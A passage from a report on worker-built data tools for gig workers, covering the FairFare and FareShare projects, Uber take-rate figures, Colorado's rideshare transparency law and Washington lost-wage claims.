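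Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what a group wants to find out. To show that a company has withheld tips, it needs only the amounts customers left and the amounts workers received. To investigate whether an app sends better jobs to some neighborhoods, it needs detailed location data from many people, so it would need much firmer rules about access and deletion before it began.

### Tools for one campaign

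Workers have little reason to keep using a tool built for a single dispute once the dispute is over. If each platform's workers build their own tool, they also duplicate work and lose a chance to organize together. Gigbox sensibly addressed both problems by covering several platforms and including a mileage log, which is useful at tax time even if nobody else joins. Workers could therefore benefit before there was enough pooled data to study.

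But an everyday app needs constant maintenance. Gigbox's code relied on 2,409 outside software packages, according to Ecosyste.ms. Updates to those packages or to a phone's operating system can break an app. A texting bot that lasts three months is much easier for a doctoral student to keep running.

Technology may not be the main obstacle. Stein and colleagues cite a review of 25 failed computing projects on wages and working conditions, in which researchers traced the failures to individuals' adoption of the technology, hostile relations between workers and employers, and larger institutions. A better app could help with adoption but would do much less about employer retaliation.

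### Obtaining the data by law

The most serious challenge to Calacci's emphasis on worker-built tools comes from a study that used platform records. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, using records the drivers had obtained from Uber through their data access rights. The researchers worked with drivers and union organizers to compare pay and job allocation before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies the price and pay for each trip.

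They found that pay fell, Uber's share of fares grew, and drivers spent more time waiting for work. Pay also became less predictable, and inequality between drivers increased. Each driver contributed about 5,800 trips on average, more than the total number of orders in the final Shipt dataset. But the sample included only 258 drivers, who may not have been typical of British drivers. A before-and-after comparison also can't easily separate the effects of the new algorithm from those of other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same trips.

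Access requests have a big advantage for this kind of study because they can recover years of past work. Gigbox could record shifts only after a worker installed it, so it would have missed the period before a pay change unless the worker already had the app or had saved screenshots. A phone tracker also cannot record what the passenger paid.

The study weakens the claim that workers must always collect data themselves, but it supports the case for pooling data, because no single driver's file could have shown that inequality between drivers was growing. Like the Shipt workers, the drivers also needed organizers and researchers to combine and interpret the records.

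Access also depends on the company's cooperation. Worker Info Exchange complained in 2020 that Uber and Ola used "lengthy and convoluted request processes" that often produced little or no data. Uber said it had given drivers everything they were entitled to. During the European case that ended with a 2021 order to share data, the company said drivers might not receive their full GPS records because of concerns about users' privacy. Calacci and Pentland note that drivers could have recorded those routes on their own phones. Many campaigns would do best to use both company data and workers' own records, and check one against the other. In most of the United States, which has no general equivalent of the GDPR, workers usually have to rely more on their own records.

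The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is due to give European workers stronger rights. It set a deadline of December 2, 2026 for member states to put it into national law. The directive requires platforms to explain the automated systems they use to monitor workers and make decisions about them, and it covers self-employed workers as well as employees. It also gives employees' representatives a right to be consulted when a platform introduces or substantially changes such systems. This moves toward what Calacci and Stein proposed, but platforms do not need workers' agreement, and the self-employed do not have the same right to consultation.

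Other proposed changes could narrow workers' access to their data. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make what counts as personal data depend partly on who holds the data. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* raises the possibility that employers using outside AI providers could then claim that some data about their workers is not personal data. If courts accepted that claim, workers could no longer use access requests to obtain that data.

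## FairFare and FareShare, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, researchers from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory offered to help Colorado Independent Drivers United, a union of rideshare drivers, collect data on its members' work. A rideshare transparency bill that the union supported had recently failed in the state legislature, and the union wanted to try again in 2024. Some of its organizers blamed the defeat on poor preparation. They thought legislators trusted company lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data, according to *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025).

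### Choosing a question

Drivers first wanted to investigate bonuses, because they suspected that the apps deliberately kept them from qualifying. But an offer stayed on the screen for only 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver was on the road, so taking screenshots would have been tedious and dangerous. In late July an organizer suggested studying the take rate, the share of the rider's price, excluding tips, that the platform keeps. Drivers already had a rough idea of it from their riders. Some riders got into the car angry about the price, and drivers had calmed them down by showing them how little of it went to the driver.

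To calculate a take rate, the researchers needed to know what the passenger paid and what the driver earned for the same ride. They proposed putting a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan it and enter the price, drivers would enter their pay, and the researchers would match the two using the car's code and the time. Drivers rejected this plan because it could get them deactivated. A passenger might complain that the driver had brought up pay, or Uber might treat the flyer as third-party advertising, which its terms prohibit.

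A member of the team then found that the payroll-data service Argyle could supply both amounts. To check its accuracy, one researcher requested rides from another who drove for Uber, and Argyle's records matched what both saw in the app. The union approved the new method, and the team began designing FairFare that September.

### How FairFare works

FairFare is a website, so drivers don't have to install anything. A driver goes through four steps:

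1. She can name the organization she belongs to, and she consents to share her data with the researchers.
2. She logs in to her Uber account through Argyle, which retrieves her entire work history and updates it daily.
3. She receives a text message with a link to a short survey, which asks what she thinks Uber's take rate is, what would be fair and what affects it most.
4. She sees the average, highest and lowest take rates on her own rides.

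The researchers then combined the drivers' records and gave the union slides with charts and plain explanations. The first set, from October 2023, made two comparisons: airport rides with other rides, and surge rides, for which Uber raises prices when demand is high, with ordinary rides. During the Colorado study, organizers could not open the FairFare dashboard themselves. This protected drivers' privacy better than the Shipt bot's export command had, but the union depended on the researchers for every new analysis.

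The study covered only Uber, because Argyle's Lyft data did not include rider prices at the time.

### Safeguards and remaining risks

FairFare stores names, contact details and account IDs separately from trips and earnings. Access rules in the database let each driver retrieve only her own records. Broader access requires an administrator key, which the research team does not share. Drivers can also ask to have their data deleted. The team handled these requests by hand at first and later automated them, so deletion is now immediate.

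These measures protect drivers from one another and from most outsiders, but drivers still have to trust the researchers who hold the key. Separating names from trips is also weak protection against Uber, which could identify drivers by matching trip times and places with its own records if it obtained the data. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that a company might get the data through a subpoena or court order.

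Drivers avoided a risky conversation with passengers by giving Argyle access to their accounts, but Calacci and colleagues list resale of the data by Argyle as a danger. Mateescu had reported that the company sold worker data to payday lenders. Its terms allow it to share a worker's data only with partners the worker has approved, and they state that it has no relationship with companies such as Uber. Calacci's team planned to develop its own collection method to avoid relying on Argyle.

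### Calculating the take rate

FairFare uses this formula:

Take rate = platform fees ÷ (rider price − tips) × 100

The union recruited 45 drivers by email, through WhatsApp and at the airport. The drivers' records covered 76,625 rides from January 2017 to November 2024. The table shows the averages per ride, and its last column shows the result of applying the formula to those averages.

| Rides | Number | Rider price | Uber's fees | Driver's base pay | Tip | Reported average take rate | Formula applied to averages |
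|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76,625 | $24.71 | $7.44 | $13.60 | $2.82 | 30% | 34% |
| Surge | 9,756 | $30.64 | $10.38 | $13.80 | $3.36 | 31% | 38% |
| Airport | 9,461 | $58.74 | $17.31 | $30.12 | $7.54 | 29% | 34% |

Dividing $7.44 by $24.71 gives 30 percent, which matches the reported rate. But the formula excludes tips, so if the $24.71 includes the tip, the correct price to use is $21.89, and Uber's share is 34 percent.

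Both figures could be right, because an average of rates can differ from a ratio of averages. If Uber takes $1 from a $10 ride and $20 from a $50 ride, its rates are 10 and 40 percent, which average 25 percent. But it has kept $21 of the $60 that riders paid, or 35 percent. Expensive rides carry more weight in the second calculation, while the first counts every ride equally. Calacci and colleagues appear to have averaged the rates of individual rides, because dividing the average fee by the average price in the surge figures gives 34 percent with tips included and 38 percent without them, not 31.

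An appendix to the paper gives the average price of the same 76,625 rides as $17.99. This is probably a mistake, because Uber's fees and the driver's base pay alone add up to $21.04.

The researchers also removed rides with negative take rates, which can occur when Uber gives a rider a discount and absorbs the loss. Removing them raises the average. If a quarter of rides had a rate of −10 percent and the rest averaged 30 percent, the average for all rides would be 20 percent. The researchers don't say in the paper how many rides they removed. In 2026 an Uber executive told Colorado legislators that the company lost money on about 25 percent of its rides in the state, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026). Uber may have been counting insurance and other costs, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of rides had negative take rates as FairFare calculates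 them.

### What the rides showed

Drivers in the survey guessed on average that Uber took 55 percent, and they thought 21 percent would be fair. Uber's actual share for these drivers was 33 percent. This may differ from the overall 30 percent because it averages drivers instead of rides.

Rates also varied widely around the average. They rose to about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24 percent in 2024. Schwarz (2025) reports in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* that a few rides had rates as high as 80 percent and some had rates as low as 10 percent. Samantha Dalal, one of the lead researchers, told Schwarz that drivers have trouble establishing a stable routine when they can't predict how much the platform will take.

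Uber's most common rate was about 39 percent on surge rides and 27 percent on others. Riders paid about $6 more for a surge ride than for the average ride, while drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher. Base pay leaves out bonuses, so this comparison may make surge pricing look worse for drivers than it was. Calacci and colleagues also report that Uber took more from airport rides, based on the most common rate, but the average rate was slightly lower for airport rides than for all rides.

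The 45 union contacts are not a representative sample of Colorado's drivers, but the result does not seem to be specific to that state. Another 440 drivers outside Colorado contributed 758,409 rides, with an average take rate of 28 percent.

A take rate also differs from a profit margin because the company pays expenses out of its share. Uber and Lyft told legislators in 2026 that state requirements, including more expensive insurance, cost them over 20 percent of each ride. If that is correct, and if FairFare's fees include those costs, much of the 30 percent went to expenses. FairFare's data can't settle this because its formula does not separate insurance from the rest of Uber's fees.

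### Influence on Colorado's law

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75, the Transportation Network Company Transparency Act, on June 5, 2024. In their 2025 preprint, Calacci and colleagues wrote that organizers credited FairFare with helping to influence the bill's language and passage. In the conclusion, they made the stronger claim that the data "directly influenced" the language. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues mentioned only influence on "state-level advocacy."

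The main evidence that the research influenced the law is a single 45-minute interview with two of the union's officers. One said the research "helped us demand the need for transparency in our bill." The officers had reason to be generous, since they hoped to keep working with the researchers, and one of the paper's authors worked part-time as an organizer for the union. Calacci and colleagues disclose this and warn that it probably biased the answers. They also say they cannot trace any phrase in the law to their data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the British study of Uber pay, repeats the claim of influence but offers no separate evidence for it.

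The union had sought a transparency law before FairFare existed, and FairFare plausibly helped organizers argue for the bill. They told the researchers that they felt better prepared in negotiations, and that rides with take rates of 80 percent or more backed up drivers' stories.

The average take rate of 30 percent was less useful to the organizers because it was much less striking than the figures publicized earlier. More Perfect Union, a news outlet that covers labor, had quoted Dalal's preliminary finding that the most common take rate was about 53 percent on surge rides and 46 percent on others. Calacci and colleagues write that when the data did not support organizers' arguments, the organizers looked for ways to produce data that did. A ride with an extreme take rate is fair evidence that such rides happen, which is nearly enough to justify a transparency law, but it can't show what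 drivers usually experience.

This became a problem in 2026, when Colorado legislators considered limiting the take rate to 20 percent on every ride. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1273* (2026) cited "anecdotal reports" of companies taking 60 or even 70 percent. One sponsor said that studies showed drivers keeping an average of 40 percent of fares, which is hard to reconcile with FairFare's results. Uber said that it would have to double its prices in the state. The Colorado union testified in favor of the bill. A Senate committee rejected it six to three on May 12, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1273* (2026).

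### What the law requires

Since February 1, 2025, companies have had to show drivers and riders how much the rider paid and how much the driver received, both before tips. Drivers can now calculate the take rate from these figures, though the law does not use that term. Rostain's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* gives an example in which the rider pays $70 and the driver gets $25, leaving 64 percent for the company, taxes and other charges.

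Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025) explains the other main requirements:

- Before a driver accepts a ride, the company must show her the pay and the estimated time and distance.
- A company that deactivates a driver must generally explain why. She has 30 days to challenge the decision, and the company normally has 14 days to respond.
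- Twice a year, starting on August 1, 2026, companies must give the state data on deactivations, a sample of rides, and each driver's time, miles and pay.
- For a violation, the state can order a company to pay $1,000 to each person affected, plus fines of $100 per violation.

The twice-yearly reports become public records once the state removes identifying details. Unions could eventually use them to get much of the data FairFare collects, for Lyft as well as Uber.

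Uber sued three weeks before the pay disclosures took effect, arguing that they violated its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block them, according to the Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). Uber argued that the numbers would mislead riders because its fees vary from ride to ride, and because it could mention costs such as insurance only in smaller type. The second complaint has some merit, since a rider who sees only the two totals may assume that Uber keeps the difference. The judge also suggested that the rules on timing and on giving such context less prominence might be a substantial burden.

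Rostain reports that companies have shown both totals since the deadline. Uber also stopped letting riders tip during the trip and no longer let some drivers choose their preferred areas. It attributed both changes to the law, although the law does not prohibit tipping during a ride. Many drivers saw the loss of area preferences as retaliation.

Uber and the state settled the case in November 2025 without disclosing the terms, as Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reports. The state updated its guidance three days after Uber moved to dismiss the case, and the guidance still required companies to show both totals in larger type than other information. The disclosure rules therefore remained in place going into 2026. The totals don't prove that companies are following the rules on deactivation, and the reports due from August 2026 are a better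 test of that.

### FareShare and lost wages

In Washington State, drivers who successfully challenge a deactivation can recover lost pay. Seattle introduced this right in 2021, and House Bill 2076 extended protection statewide in 2022. Drivers Union, the state's largest rideshare union, represents drivers in these appeals. Rao, Dalal, Calacci and colleagues worked with the union to build a tool that calculates how much a driver is owed (*FareShare*, 2025).

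The calculation uses the driver's earnings over the 12 weeks before deactivation. Suppose she earned $10,080 in those 84 days, or $120 a day including days off. If Uber wrongly locked her out for 30 days, it would owe her $3,600 plus interest, which FareShare sets at 12 percent by default. If the platform neither supplies her earnings nor accepts the union's evidence, a flat $200 a day applies instead.

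Before FareShare, union staff spent 20 to 25 minutes photographing a driver's earnings screens. The legal team then took two to three hours to type the figures into a spreadsheet and calculate the interest. It was easy to confuse one August with another, and a missing week meant asking the driver to come back.

With FareShare, the driver signs up through FairFare in two or three minutes and links her Uber or Lyft account. Her records arrive within 24 hours. An attorney then enters the date of deactivation and gets a report in about two minutes. Rao and colleagues estimate that this could cut the work by over 95 percent. Their timings are consistent with that estimate but leave out the wait for data and cases where the tool fails. Staff also kept taking screenshots as backup evidence, so they did not save all of that time.

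In a three-month trial that ended on March 31, 2025, 122 users connected 178 accounts. Thirty-five accounts, or 20 percent, delivered no data. Most of the failures involved Uber accounts and came from errors at Argyle that neither the union nor the researchers could fix. One attorney said long-term use would require something like "an IT guy who does this."

When the tool worked, attorneys found more uses for it. In one case, they used FareShare's location data to show that a driver had made a trip in Vancouver, Washington, that the company had left out. They also wanted drivers' full histories, even though the lost-wage formula needs only 12 weeks of records, to support their legal arguments and avoid calling drivers back in.

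The trial did not measure whether drivers recovered more money or got it sooner. The union helped more than 1,400 drivers get back onto the apps and recover about $3.5 million, mostly before FareShare.

FareShare was still in use when Rao and colleagues wrote their paper in spring 2025, and its latest published count is 178 accounts. FairFare, which also handles FareShare's sign-ups, had data on about 800,000 rides in November 2024. By December 2025 it had data on four million rides from more than a thousand accounts.

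### Trust and consent

Signing up sometimes frightened drivers. Uber emailed one driver a security warning that someone had logged in from Chicago, while he was in the union's office near Seattle. A driver who has already lost access to one app has good reason to worry about losing another. Staff had to reassure people that the sign-up had triggered the warning.

Because FareShare used FairFare's sign-up process, drivers had to agree to take part in a university study and then separately choose to share their data with the union. Some found the wording of the university's consent form intimidating or hard to follow, especially if English was not their first language. Others missed the sharing button, so their attorneys received no records and sometimes asked the researchers to send the data manually.

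Organizers wanted drivers' data to be shared with the union by default, with staff whom drivers already trusted explaining the terms. The organizers had a good case, since these drivers had come to the union for help and had to authorize it to represent them. But staff often completed the sign-up on the driver's phone, and a driver who needs her job back may not feel free to refuse. Sharing by default would make it even easier for her to hand over years of location data without realizing it.

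Rao and colleagues suggest letting unions run FareShare as their own service, with their own consent rules, and share data with universities under a separate agreement. A driver could then get help with her claim without joining a study. The researchers did not interview drivers about the tool, so it is unclear which arrangement drivers would prefer.
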